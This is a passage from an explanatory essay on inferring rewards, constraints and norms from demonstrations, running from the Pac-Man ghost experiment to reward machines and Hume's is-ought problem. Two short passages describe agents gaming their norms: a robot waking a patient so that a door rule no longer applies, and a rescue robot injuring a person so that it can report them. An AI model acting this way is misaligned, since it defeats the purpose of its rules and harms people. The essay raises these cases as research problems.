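The driver in the first row does not care about sustainability, yet the method assigns it a weight of 15%. This happens because fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver worried about emissions often choose the same streets. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee the right weights when values are correlated like this.

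The error is harmless for choosing routes. It matters more for explanation, which was their main reason for preferring named values to copied behaviour. If a system reported that this driver chose this route partly for the sake of the environment, it would be wrong, and more footage of the same trips would not correct it. Real values probably overlap at least as much as these do, since a considerate act is often also kind and prudent.

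The near-perfect results in the fire test also came under favourable conditions. A formula supplied the ratings, so the simulated experts never contradicted themselves. In the second stage, the algorithm received each agent's full policy, the exact probability of every action in every situation. An observer of real people would have only a sample of their actions. No humans took part in either test, and the researchers say they still need to try the method on real data about sequences of decisions.

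They list several assumptions that may not hold for real people. People may disagree on what a value means, since "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Priorities may also change with the setting, as when a driver who usually wants to save time cares more about pollution in a crowded neighbourhood. The simulated agents consider anything other than the listed values only to break a tie.

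The weighted sum also restricts the model, because it implies that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, provided that both have some weight. Norms enter the model only through their effects, such as the chance that someone will detect and punish a violation. Such an agent breaks a rule whenever doing so is worth the risk, and it cannot represent a rule that it would keep regardless.

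### Pac-Man and the ghosts

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent had to learn something that sounds more like a rule. The agent played Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Two capsules make the ghosts "scared" for a while, during which Pac-Man can eat them for extra points. The researchers decided that eating ghosts would count as wrong, and left the agent to learn this from 100 games in which the demonstrator avoided eating them.

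The demonstrator was another program, which the researchers trained on the ordinary game with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They then made it take a random action 3% of the time to imitate human error. They applied Abbeel and Ng's form of IRL to its games and, as a check, to 100 games by an agent that played only for points. The inferred weights below are in thousandths, and only their relative sizes matter.

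| Event | Reward in the game | Inferred from ordinary play | Inferred from play that spares ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Winning | +500 | +139 | +55 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +282 | −971 |
| Losing | −500 | −949 | −234 |

In the last column, the weight for ghosts has the right sign and a very large magnitude. An agent that maximised the reward in that column ate only 0.03 ghosts per game on average. It also played well, with an average score of 1,269, when the maximum possible without eating ghosts was 1,370.

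The sizes of the weights are less reliable. In the real game a ghost is worth less than half as much as a win, but in the weights inferred from ordinary play it is worth twice as much as a win. Noothigattu and colleagues describe these weights as almost equivalent to the true ones in the best way to play they imply. That may well be right, because a good player tries to eat ghosts and win under either set. But anyone who used the weights to judge what the player cared about would be badly misled. Similarly, in the last column eating a ghost is about four times as bad as losing the game, while in the rewards that shaped the demonstrator it was at most twice as bad.

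The researchers then combined the learned policy with a second one that played only for points and averaged 1,676. A contextual bandit chose between them at every step. A bandit algorithm learns by trial and error which of several options brings the most reward, and a contextual one also considers the current situation, here the distance to the nearest scared ghost. The bandit's reward was a mixture of the learned reward and the game's own, weighted by a number λ that the designers set between 0, where only the score counted, and 1, where only the learned reward did.

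With moderate values of λ, the bandit played for points while no ghost was scared, since there was then none to eat, and switched to the learned policy as soon as one was. An observer can see which policy is in control at each moment, which the researchers consider a main advantage of their design. They also argue that demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid without being good at winning.

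How much Pac-Man held back from eating ghosts depended on λ, a number the designers had to choose themselves, which set how much the lesson from the demonstrations counted relative to points. With the same demonstrations, it ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when λ was above 0.22. The researchers did not compare their agent with a policy cloned from the same 100 games, so this experiment does not show an advantage over imitation either.

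Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what would make such a policy ethical. The question is fair, because Noothigattu's group published a later version of the work under a title about teaching agents "ethical values". They answer that nothing in the design makes the policy ethical. They argue that to call an action morally right or wrong, the system would need a reward function that represents morality alone. The demonstrator was trying to win as well as to spare the ghosts, so the reward function inferred from the demonstrations mixes a penalty for eating ghosts with rewards for dots and winning, and represents neither good conduct alone nor good play alone.

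The mixing is a fault, but it may be fixable. The researchers knew the game's own rewards, so in principle they could have separated out what the demonstrations added. That would isolate the rule about ghosts, but it wouldn't make the rule a moral one. The rule existed only because the designers chose it, and if they had trained the demonstrator to hunt ghosts at any cost, the same procedure would have learned that just as accurately.

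### The difference between a limit and a price

In all three experiments the system learned how much a ghost, a minute or an onion was worth, and the agent would give it up for enough of something else. A constraint is a limit on how a task may be done, which designers keep separate from the reward for doing it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to infer such limits from demonstrations. They point out that a rule such as not hitting pedestrians is more natural to express as a prohibition than as a penalty.

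IRL usually takes the limits as given and infers the reward, whereas constraint inference, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, takes the reward as given and infers the limits. In the corridor, the designers might assume that staff want only to walk as few steps as possible, with a reward of −1 per step. They would then expect 88% of trips to take the short route past the sleeping patient. If all ten recorded trips went the long way round, something besides distance would have to explain it, because the probability of that happening under the designers' assumption would be less than one in a billion.

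Scobee and Sastry start from the maximum-entropy formula, with its constant written out:

P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all permitted paths. Forbidding something removes paths from that sum. Z gets smaller, so each remaining path becomes more likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out as much expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrators did. Banning the patient's door raises the probability of each observed trip from 12% to 100%. In a larger problem the program adds constraints one at a time, and at each step picks the one that helps most.

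On its own, this procedure would ban too much, because forbidding any path that nobody took makes the observed paths more likely. Even one trip round the door would favour a ban on using it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of the objective with an adjustable penalty on the size of the constraint set, so the program adds a constraint only if it makes the observed paths likely enough to outweigh the penalty.

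A ban and a finite penalty can produce similar behaviour in the recorded cases and very different behaviour elsewhere. The table compares a weight of −4.2 on passing the door, which fitted staff who took another route 9 times in 10, with a ban on passing it while a patient is asleep inside.

| Situation | Share going around, with a price | Share going around, with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detour of 6 steps | 90% | 100% |
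| Detour of 10 steps | 14% | 100% |
| Detour of 20 steps | fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 100% |
| Detour of 6 steps, room empty | 12% | 12% |

The ban allows for the possibility that going around may simply be a rule people follow. It also stops applying when the patient leaves, as it should, because it is tied to a feature of the situation rather than to a particular turn. But it has no exceptions, so a robot under this ban would take the detour even while carrying a defibrillator, unless someone had specified emergencies as a separate feature.

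A constrained MDP offers an option in between, giving each violation a weight and the agent a budget for the total. With a budget of zero, no violation is allowed. With a budget of one door per night, the robot could pass a sleeping patient once but not twice, however many steps the second pass would save. If each pass only carried a penalty in the reward, the robot could pass as often as the steps saved outweighed the penalty.

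Inferring bans requires very good demonstrators. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, because the method assigns banned paths a probability of zero. It would learn nothing about the door from the staff who went around 9 times in 10. One ghost eaten by accident in the 100 demonstration games would have kept it from learning the rule.

The result also depends on the assumed reward. If the staff go the long way because it passes a window with a view, a program that assumes they care only about distance will infer that the door is forbidden. As one remedy, Scobee and Sastry suggest first learning the reward from a situation without the constraint. They learned how people normally walk from recordings of people crossing an empty space, then used later recordings to detect an obstacle. For a social norm, the equivalent would be footage of the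 same people in a place where the norm did not apply, which may be hard to find.

Even a correctly inferred constraint need not be a norm. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. On one road, nobody drives faster than 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and nobody accelerates at more than 4 m/s², because the engine is not powerful enough. Their method treats both as the same kind of constraint, and a record of the car's movements does not show that the first is a rule drivers could break while the second is a physical limit. The difference would matter if the car had a more powerful engine, because drivers could then accelerate faster but the speed limit would still apply.

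Later work relaxed some of these requirements. Malik and colleagues built on the same formula in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their method estimates how permissible each action is in each situation. It alternates between finding the best behaviour under the current estimates and revising those estimates to fit the demonstrations. They found that the learned constraints could be used by an agent with a different body or task. This is one practical reason to keep limits separate from rewards, since a cleaning robot and a linen robot have different jobs but should both avoid waking the same patient.

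Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, studied demonstrators who sometimes break the rules, as drivers might exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Their method learns "soft" constraints, each with a penalty for violating it. It starts with the known reward for the task and uses maximum-entropy IRL to estimate what has to be subtracted from that reward to explain the demonstrations. The resulting penalties are on the same scale as the task reward but separate from it. This would fix the problem with the Pac-Man agent, and Glazier and colleagues themselves object that the Pac-Man method gives no way to extract the constraints or move them to another setting.

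They tested the method on grids of 81 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal. An ordinary move reduced the agent's reward by 4, and each violation reduced it by 50. With hard constraints, the method did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's. With soft constraints and a 10% chance that any action would go wrong, it rarely inferred constraints that did not exist, and it did better with more demonstrations. They then rearranged the grid and gave the agent 50 new demonstrations. Over 50 such trials, agents that kept the penalties from the first grid learned faster and earned more reward than agents that started from scratch. But the colours and actions that carried penalties meant the same thing in both grids, so nothing had to be translated, unlike when onions had to be translated into money.

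A soft constraint is still a penalty to be weighed against other rewards, even though the designers record it separately. If a violation loses 50 points and a move loses 4, an agent that maximises its reward will go up to 12 moves out of its way to respect the constraint, but will break it to save 13 moves. This may be right for a speed limit, but it is harder to accept for a rule against hitting pedestrians. Demonstrations alone do not show which kind of rule the agent has seen, because a large penalty and a ban produce the same behaviour until breaking the rule would gain more than the penalty takes away.

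Glazier and colleagues counted only the constraints their method wrongly inferred, not the ones it missed. They explain that if no sensible path goes near a forbidden square, the demonstrations contain no information about it. Much of ordinary morality would be missing from demonstrations for the same reason. Staff who carry linen at night have no reason to open the drugs cupboard, so the footage would never show the robot that it must not open it.

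## The view that machines should infer explicit norms

The simplest way for a nurse to keep the linen robot out of the drugs cupboard is to tell it to stay out, but this works only if the robot can store that as an explicit rule. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that machines need explicit norms, which people can question and correct. They were responding to the proposal by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark to align machines with human values through IRL. Arnold and his colleagues don't object to learning from behaviour, but they claim that IRL alone cannot produce an agent that follows norms, because the agent could not account for its actions or learn norms that depend on what happened earlier.

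### Accounting for an action

Arnold and colleagues hold that a machine living among people must be able to answer the kinds of questions people ask about one another's actions. If someone opens a fire hydrant in the street, for example, the neighbours will want to know what she intended, because that affects which consequences they hold her responsible for. They will ask for her reasons, which may be as narrow as getting water out or as broad as saving a house. They will also have norms in mind, which can conflict, since putting out a fire may break the water restrictions during a drought. And they may ask what else she could have done, and whether she would have done the same on an ordinary day.

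If asked why it went the long way round, the linen robot with an inferred reward can report the two routes' scores and predict what it would have done if the detour had been longer, but it cannot give a reason that the person asking would recognise. Arnold and colleagues make the same point with a machine that has learned to stand in line. Asked about this behaviour, the machine might truthfully reply that this is what it has learned "standing in line" means. The person asking probably wanted to hear that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how a line works.

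They overstate their case when they say IRL offers no values, utilities or rules that anyone could look up and change. An engineer can read and edit a reward with two named weights in a minute. The complaint applies much better to a neural network that scores situations from 18 inputs, like the one trained on the onion game. Even so, editing a weight is different from correcting a mistaken idea of what the rule is.

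The same research group later built systems that do answer such questions. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that satisfies a set of explicit rules as far as it can. When a user asks why it did something, it compares its actions with alternatives and reports which rules those would have broken. People rated its answers for intelligibility and trust, among other things, but only against variants of the same system, so the study does not show that they would prefer these answers to ones based on a reward. In a companion system (*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, 2019), the user can ask which rules the agent broke, add a rule with "you must", or begin with "suppose" to ask how it would behave under a different rule. Explicit norms evidently make good explanations possible, but people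 supplied the norms in both systems, so it remains an open question whether a machine can learn them by watching.

### A robot that has to take turns

Arnold and colleagues state the argument about history mathematically, with three abstract states and two norms, but it has the same structure as an ordinary case of taking turns. Suppose the linen store lies between Ward A and Ward B, and the robot carries one load at a time and should alternate between the wards. A robot that starts at Ward A and behaves correctly will visit the store, Ward B, the store, Ward A, and so on. Each time it is in the store, the right action depends on which ward it visited last.

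If the state records only where the robot is, no reward function can teach it to do this. From the store, the most it can earn by each choice is

Q(go to B) = r(store, go to B) + γV(B)

Q(go to A) = r(store, go to A) + γV(A),

where V is the best total available from a ward onwards and γ is the discount factor. Nothing in either line depends on where the robot has just been. If the first total is larger, its best policy is to go to Ward B every time, and if the second is larger, to go to Ward A every time. If they are equal, taking turns is an optimal policy, but so is never visiting Ward A again. Every reward on these states therefore has an optimal policy that never alternates.

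Arnold and colleagues say that such a policy will break the norms 50 percent of the time, but that is the best case. The figure is right if we check the fixed choice against the visits of a robot that does take turns. A robot following its own policy, however, leaves that path. If it always goes to Ward B, its first trip is correct and every later trip wrongly returns it to Ward B. If it always goes to Ward A, it is never right. If it instead chooses Ward B at random with probability x, it is right when it switches wards, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). This probability is at most one half, and reaches one half only when x is one half.

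Copying does no better if the copied policy also depends only on the robot's present location. The recordings would show staff in the store choosing each ward half the time, so the best copy would also choose between them at random. The argument is therefore more an objection to leaving out memory, with either method, than to using rewards.

### Remembering consent

In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) describe a higher-stakes case, in which a care robot should look after a patient if and only if the patient wants it to. At each time step, the patient has a 10% chance of signalling consent and a 10% chance of signalling that consent is withdrawn. The robot should act on the latest signal until a new one comes. The state records any signal the patient is giving now and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, but not which signal came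 last.

In each of 500 trials, a program that obeyed the norm produced 30 recordings of 30 steps, and a standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward from them. In every trial, an agent that pursued this reward was wrong in 30% to 70% of its time steps, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Its errors were giving care without consent and neglecting a patient who wanted it.

The consent task seems to confirm the turn-taking argument in practice, but unlike in the turn-taking case, its state contains a usable memory, the robot's own last action. The robot could do what the patient wants if the patient has just signalled, and otherwise repeat its last action. This rule uses only the present state, yet after the first signal it would never be wrong. A reward of 1 for every action that fits the rule would make it the best policy.

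The IRL agent failed for another reason. Kasenberg and colleagues gave the algorithm six features, one for each possible state, so the reward could score states but could not score an action differently depending on the state in which the robot took it. The robot's choice affects only whether the next state records care, not what the patient signals. If giving care leads to higher-scoring states on average, it does so whatever state the robot is in. Unless the two choices tie, the best policy is therefore to give care always or never, and either would be wrong about half the time, roughly as the experiment found. The experiment did not test a policy copied from the same recordings, which should have done well because the demonstrator kept repeating its last action whenever the patient gave no new signal.

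Still, using the last action as a memory is unreliable. If the robot once gives care by mistake, it will keep giving it until the patient withdraws consent again, because the mistake has overwritten its only record of the patient's wishes. A robot that stored the signal itself would correct the mistake at the next step.

### How norm inference works

This group proposes norm inference, which searches for a rule instead of a reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) developed the algorithm in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. It writes rules in linear temporal logic, which adds the time expressions "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. In plain words, the consent norm is to provide care whenever the patient gives consent, from the next step until the patient withdraws it, and to provide none whenever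 the patient withdraws consent, until the patient gives it again.

A program can translate a rule like this into an automaton, a simple device that switches between a limited number of internal settings as events occur. The consent norm needs one setting for "care wanted" and another for "care not wanted". The agent then plans over pairs, each combining a situation in the world with a setting of the automaton. Each pair records exactly as much of the past as the rule requires, so the best action again depends only on the current pair, and the usual methods for solving MDPs apply.

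Since demonstrators are imperfect, the algorithm also needs a measure of how badly someone has broken a rule. It uses the smallest number of time steps that one would have to delete from a record for the rest to satisfy the rule, with later steps counting for less:

violation cost = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the deleted steps t.

If the robot keeps giving care for three steps after the patient withdraws consent, the penalty is a little under three. The penalty grows with the length of the breach, which makes sense for loitering outside a sleeping patient's door, but not for giving someone an injection against their will, which may take a single step.

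A rule that everybody satisfies, such as "always, the door is either open or not open", has a low cost but explains nothing. The algorithm therefore subtracts the cost for an agent that acts at random, and looks for rules that the demonstrator follows much better than that agent does. It also favours short formulas. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm cannot try them all. It starts with a population of 100 formulas, then recombines and alters the best ones over 50 generations. It returns every formula that no other beats on both fit and length, and the designers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

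Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on two small tasks, running the search 20 times for each version of the fit measure. In one task, an agent kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. When the fit measure used only which states had occurred, the search found the true rule, "always be in the good state", in 2 runs and usually returned a contradiction, a rule that no behaviour could satisfy. When the measure used what the agent had done in each state, the search found the true rule in all 20 runs. The algorithm can therefore sometimes recover what an agent was trying to do from a record of almost entirely failed attempts, a modest step towards inferring the intentions that the accountability argument requires.

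In the other task, a robot vacuum cleaner that had to stop and recharge followed the rule of vacuuming until the room was clean. The algorithm never recovered this rule, and every run produced two shorter ones instead. "The room always eventually becomes clean" fits the recordings slightly better than the true rule, while "the room is always clean" fits them less well but is the shortest of the three. Kasenberg and Scheutz reply that both arguably describe the behaviour better than the true rule, since they are simpler and lead to the same actions. In other settings, though, the rules would lead to different actions. A robot that could call in a second cleaner would satisfy "eventually clean" without vacuuming at all. Norm inference is therefore ambiguous in the same way as IRL, because several norms may fit the same recorded behaviour.

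The algorithm was also slow. When it took actions into account, it needed about nine hours on average for the cleaning task, which has only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz add that a reward could represent both tasks, and that IRL would probably have found it sooner.

### When the demonstrator has no norms

Kasenberg and colleagues present the choice between the methods as a kind of wager. If demonstrators follow norms, norm inference can learn things that standard IRL cannot. If they are only maximising a reward, norm inference may still predict their behaviour well enough that little is lost by assuming they have norms.

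To test the second half of the wager, Kasenberg and colleagues put a robot in a grid of 16 squares and gave each square a random reward. The robot's moves went astray one time in five. They applied norm inference to 30 recordings of a robot maximising its reward, and a second robot then followed the inferred rules. Over 50 trials, the second robot often earned about as much as the first, though they give no average. This success is perhaps less surprising than it sounds, because the best plan in a grid like this will often be to reach a high-scoring square and stay near it, and "always be in that square" is a short rule. The test would have been harder if the robot had needed to weigh several goods against one another, as a driver weighs time against fuel.

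The experiments leave gaps in the comparison:

| Method | Demonstrator follows a norm | Demonstrator maximises a reward |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | Wrong in 30% to 70% of steps in the consent task | Assumed to work, not tested |
| Norm inference | No result for the consent task; found one of two rules in earlier, simpler tasks | Often earned about as much as the demonstrator |

Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference could in principle find the consent norm, but that the search would be very long because the rule is complex. The experiment in which IRL failed therefore did not show that their own method works.

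They compare norm inference to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it has them. They are candid in making this comparison, because the robot in the grid had no norms and the algorithm still found some. A rule that the algorithm infers from footage of people may therefore predict what they do without being one that they recognise or expect each other to follow.

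### Adding memory to the state

The obvious reply to the argument about history is to put the missing information into the state. If the state records the last ward visited, or the last signal from the patient, then taking turns and respecting consent become ordinary MDP problems. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that this works for any given example, but object that neither the robot nor its designers will know beforehand which parts of the past a norm depends on. Knowing that is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm", in which case IRL would be unnecessary. Recording the whole history would not work either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and so could not apply what it had learned.

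The reply is too strong for simple cases. Even if the designers know that the last ward matters, they may not know whether the robot should alternate between the wards or return to the same one until someone tells it to stop. The robot could learn which from demonstrations. Designers could also record a few facts that often matter, such as the last request, the last promise and whose turn it was, without knowing any particular norm. But each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so ten facts multiply it by 1,024 and twenty by more than a million.

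A similar difficulty affects norm inference. The algorithm receives a list of propositions, such as "the patient has given consent", and can build rules only from those. Its designers must have foreseen that consent would matter and given the robot a way to detect it. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, and point out that IRL also needs a list of features. They suggest that neural networks might learn the propositions from raw sensor data, though the rules might then be harder to interpret. The advantage of norm inference is therefore limited, because the algorithm works out only how a rule relates the supplied propositions over time.

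### What rewards can express

Later mathematical work supports the claim that ordinary rewards have limits. David Abel and Michael Littman, who had earlier proposed treating what is ethical as a hidden fact about the world, were part of the group that wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). They studied which tasks a reward can capture if it depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of courses of events. For each, they proved that some tasks have no suitable reward.

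Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and it is easy to adapt to a norm of equal treatment. A robot visits two patients with the same needs and may give each of them one blanket or two, as long as both get the same number. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for giving one blanket to patients 1 and 2, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for giving them two. For both policies of equal treatment to be optimal, a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂ must each equal M, the highest score any policy can get. The unequal policies score a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂. These two scores add up to 2M and neither can exceed M, so each must equal M. Any reward that makes both policies of equal treatment optimal therefore makes the unequal policies optimal too.

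This limit differs from the one in the turn-taking example because no single policy here requires memory. A reward could easily teach the robot to give everyone one blanket, but it cannot express that the robot may do either as long as it is consistent. Such failures also occur outside contrived examples. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, rewards could not express some of the sets in nearly every setting they tried. They also devised an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. The algorithm needs a full description of the task and the environment, so it would help a designer who already knows the norm but not a machine trying to learn it.

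They deliberately left out rewards and policies that depend on history. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues on agents whose policies may use everything they have observed. Under certain assumptions about what it means to prefer one policy to another, an ordinary reward can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth, "temporal γ-indifference", is roughly that what has already happened may change how much is at stake between two futures, but not which of them is better.

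Taking turns breaks the fifth condition, since a delivery to Ward B is better after a delivery to Ward A than after another to Ward B. An absolute prohibition breaks one of the other four, the continuity axiom, according to which a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is worth accepting for a gain. The theorem therefore accounts for both earlier limits, the norm that depends on history and the ban that no number of steps can outweigh. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three more kinds of task, including "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

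Arnold and colleagues were therefore right that an ordinary reward on a fixed set of states cannot express every norm. The theorems do not show whether IRL could learn the missing memory.

### Learning what to remember

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a standard way to supply memory. A reward machine is an automaton whose rewards depend on which node it is in as well as on what happens. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to turn a reward that depends on history into an ordinary one. The agent only has to track the machine's current node, as *DeepDFA* (2026) also explains. For the linen robot, two nodes are enough. In the node "last delivered to A", the robot earns a point for going to Ward B, and in "last delivered to B", it earns one for going to Ward A. Kasenberg and Scheutz used almost the same construction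 to plan with norms.

If an algorithm could infer the machine from behaviour, IRL would overcome the argument about history. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the demonstrator had to reach a recharging station, and if it got wet on the way, it had to dry off with a towel first. In the other two, it fetched coffee for an office. In each task, the algorithm searched for the machine that made the recorded actions most probable, and a second agent then pursued the inferred reward. This agent matched the demonstrator in the recharging task, averaging 1.0, and beat it in the others, with 0.68 against 0.55 and 2.0 against 1.37. It could do better because the researchers had made the demonstrator noisy. But they also gave the algorithm the number of nodes in the machine, the contents of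 each location and the possible reward values, so the designers still had to know a good deal about what the agent should remember.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, needed only an upper limit on the number of nodes. Their method relies on the fact that someone who acts differently in the same place after different histories must remember something that distinguishes those histories. Staff who leave the linen store for Ward B after visiting A, and for Ward A after visiting B, show that they remember the last ward. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and looks for the smallest machine that puts the members of each pair in different nodes. Shehab and colleagues proved that histories always suffice to recover a machine that produces the same behaviour if their length is the number of states multiplied by the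 square of the largest number of nodes allowed. For the linen robot, with three places and at most two nodes, that length is 3 × 2², or 12 steps.

A machine that produces the same behaviour may still leave out something that matters. In one of their tests, a robot had to stack blocks in a certain order without passing through a forbidden arrangement. It received a lasting reward if it succeeded. If it broke the rule, it got a small immediate reward and then nothing. In both cases it moved at random afterwards, so its later behaviour didn't show whether it had obeyed. When the algorithm could use up to four nodes, it found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the behaviour. The smallest had three nodes, one fewer than the true machine. Much the same would be true of a person who broke a rule and then carried on as normal. Guilt, blame and apology can show that a rule was broken, but only if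 the recordings include them.

This method still required someone to label the relevant features of each place. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removed that requirement too. The algorithm received only the sequence of squares an agent occupied in a 16-square grid and the agent's probability of taking each action after each history. In one task the agent had to carry things between two points while avoiding a danger zone, and in another it had to patrol four rooms in order. From histories of nine steps, the algorithm recovered both the memory and the grouping of squares into meaningful areas, but not the names, which were not in its input.

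Even if knowing what to remember nearly amounts to knowing the norm, as the reply holds, these results show that a machine needs neither in advance, because it can learn them together. Kasenberg and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that other mechanisms, such as the internal memory of recurrent neural networks, might learn the extra state along with a reward. Their objection holds against standard IRL, but it is much weaker when the algorithm can also infer an automaton.

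The practical obstacles remain large. The patrol task involved only 16 squares, yet comparing all the nine-step histories produced about 414 million pairs and used almost 25 gigabytes of memory. A version that selected which histories to query needed less than a hundredth of that memory for its pairs and found the right answer in 29 of 30 trials. But it had to be able to query how the demonstrator would act after any history it selected, whereas people watching a hospital ward can observe only what happens. Shehab and colleagues call the method a foundational step, not a complete practical solution.

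Some researchers combine the two approaches by using IRL to find explicit rules. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) uses maximum-entropy IRL to work out how probable the demonstrations would be under each candidate rule. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) list not knowing what memory a task requires as one of three main difficulties in learning tasks that unfold over time. They report that their method efficiently identifies a task's automaton from only one or two demonstrations.

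There is little difference between inferring rewards and inferring norms once a reward has a state machine attached. The accountability argument holds up better than the argument about history. In the patrol task, the algorithm found 36 solutions that differed only in how they numbered the nodes and areas. A care robot could likewise learn to behave correctly in "node 2" with nothing to link that node to the patient's consent. Somebody would still have to inspect the state machine and label the node.

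### Norms alongside rewards

Arnold and colleagues keep rewards in their hybrid design, but the agent maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy its norms. They illustrate this with a grid that has two goals, where a norm forbids the nearer one. An ordinary learner heads for the nearer goal, whereas one that also has the norm goes to the other. The designers do not have to guess how large a penalty would be enough, which was the problem with the Pac-Man agent's λ.

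The recent doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* continues in this direction. It builds on an agent that learns to do its task while giving priority to compliance with norms, and adds a supervisor made up of advisers representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law. The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in a given situation, so a ban on speeding, for instance, can have exceptions. The design needs explicit norms to start with, and the thesis acknowledges that people often have to write them by hand. To reduce this work, it offers an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons for setting a norm aside. An explicit norm can thus have the flexibility that Russell and his colleagues thought rules lacked, but a person or an algorithm must compile the list of exceptions.

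The thesis also identifies a new problem, which it calls norm avoidance. An agent that wants a reward may learn to game its norms, for example by creating circumstances in which a norm does not apply. A robot in a hurry could comply with the rule against passing the door while the patient is asleep by waking the patient first. Staff would see that this defeats the purpose of the rule, but the formula does not include that purpose. Stating a norm explicitly makes it easier to inspect but also gives an agent an exact wording to get around.

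Inferring explicit norms also does not fill the gaps in what people demonstrate. Arnold and colleagues observe that norms exist partly so that nobody has to try forbidden things to find out about them, and a robot should not need experience of stabbing to know that it must not stab anyone. But norm inference learns from the same footage as IRL, in which no one opens the drugs cupboard or is tempted to. If the people in the footage shoplift, both methods will learn from that behaviour.

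Scheutz, in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, puts more weight on teaching machines norms in words while they learn a task. One of his examples is a rescue robot told to find and report wounded people. When it finds someone unhurt, whom its instructions do not allow it to report, it injures them so that it can. Scheutz thinks such cases are hard to prevent without telling the robot explicitly what it may not do, and that relying on observation alone may not be practical. But instruction depends on the instructor, who may not know the relevant norms well enough to state them, or may want the robot to break them.

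## The view that behaviour cannot show what ought to be done

Suppose an algorithm correctly works out the staff's rule that nobody should pass the door of a sleeping patient. It has then learned what the staff do, and perhaps what they expect of one another, but there is still the question of whether the robot ought to follow the rule. Some critics argue that no amount of footage could settle this question, whether the algorithm copies the behaviour, infers a reward from it or infers a norm.

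### From "is" to "ought"

The argument goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be without explaining the step. He could not see how the second kind of statement could follow from the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that reason discovers the facts of a case, but that people judge someone virtuous or vicious only when those facts make them feel approval or disapproval.

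The slogan "no ought from an is" is false if taken literally. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, discusses a counterexample by the logician A. N. Prior. If tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The argument is valid and its conclusion contains an "ought", but it gives no moral guidance, because the conclusion would have consequences for New Zealanders only if the premise were false. Singer therefore narrows the claim to say that no valid argument goes from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion, meaning one that has implications for what ought to happen in the circumstances the premises describe.

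Singer proves this from a modest assumption about language, that a sentence is true or false relative to the facts and to a standard for what ought to be done. On one standard for the corridor, staff ought to go around the sleeping patient, and on another, they ought to take the shorter route. The premise "staff go around 9 times in 10" is compatible with both, since people can meet a standard or fall short of it. In a valid argument, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, so where the premise holds, the conclusion must be compatible with both standards too. Someone undecided between the standards before watching the footage cannot deduce from it which is correct. A million more trips would not help, because they would only add premises of the same kind.

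### Why better data does not solve the problem

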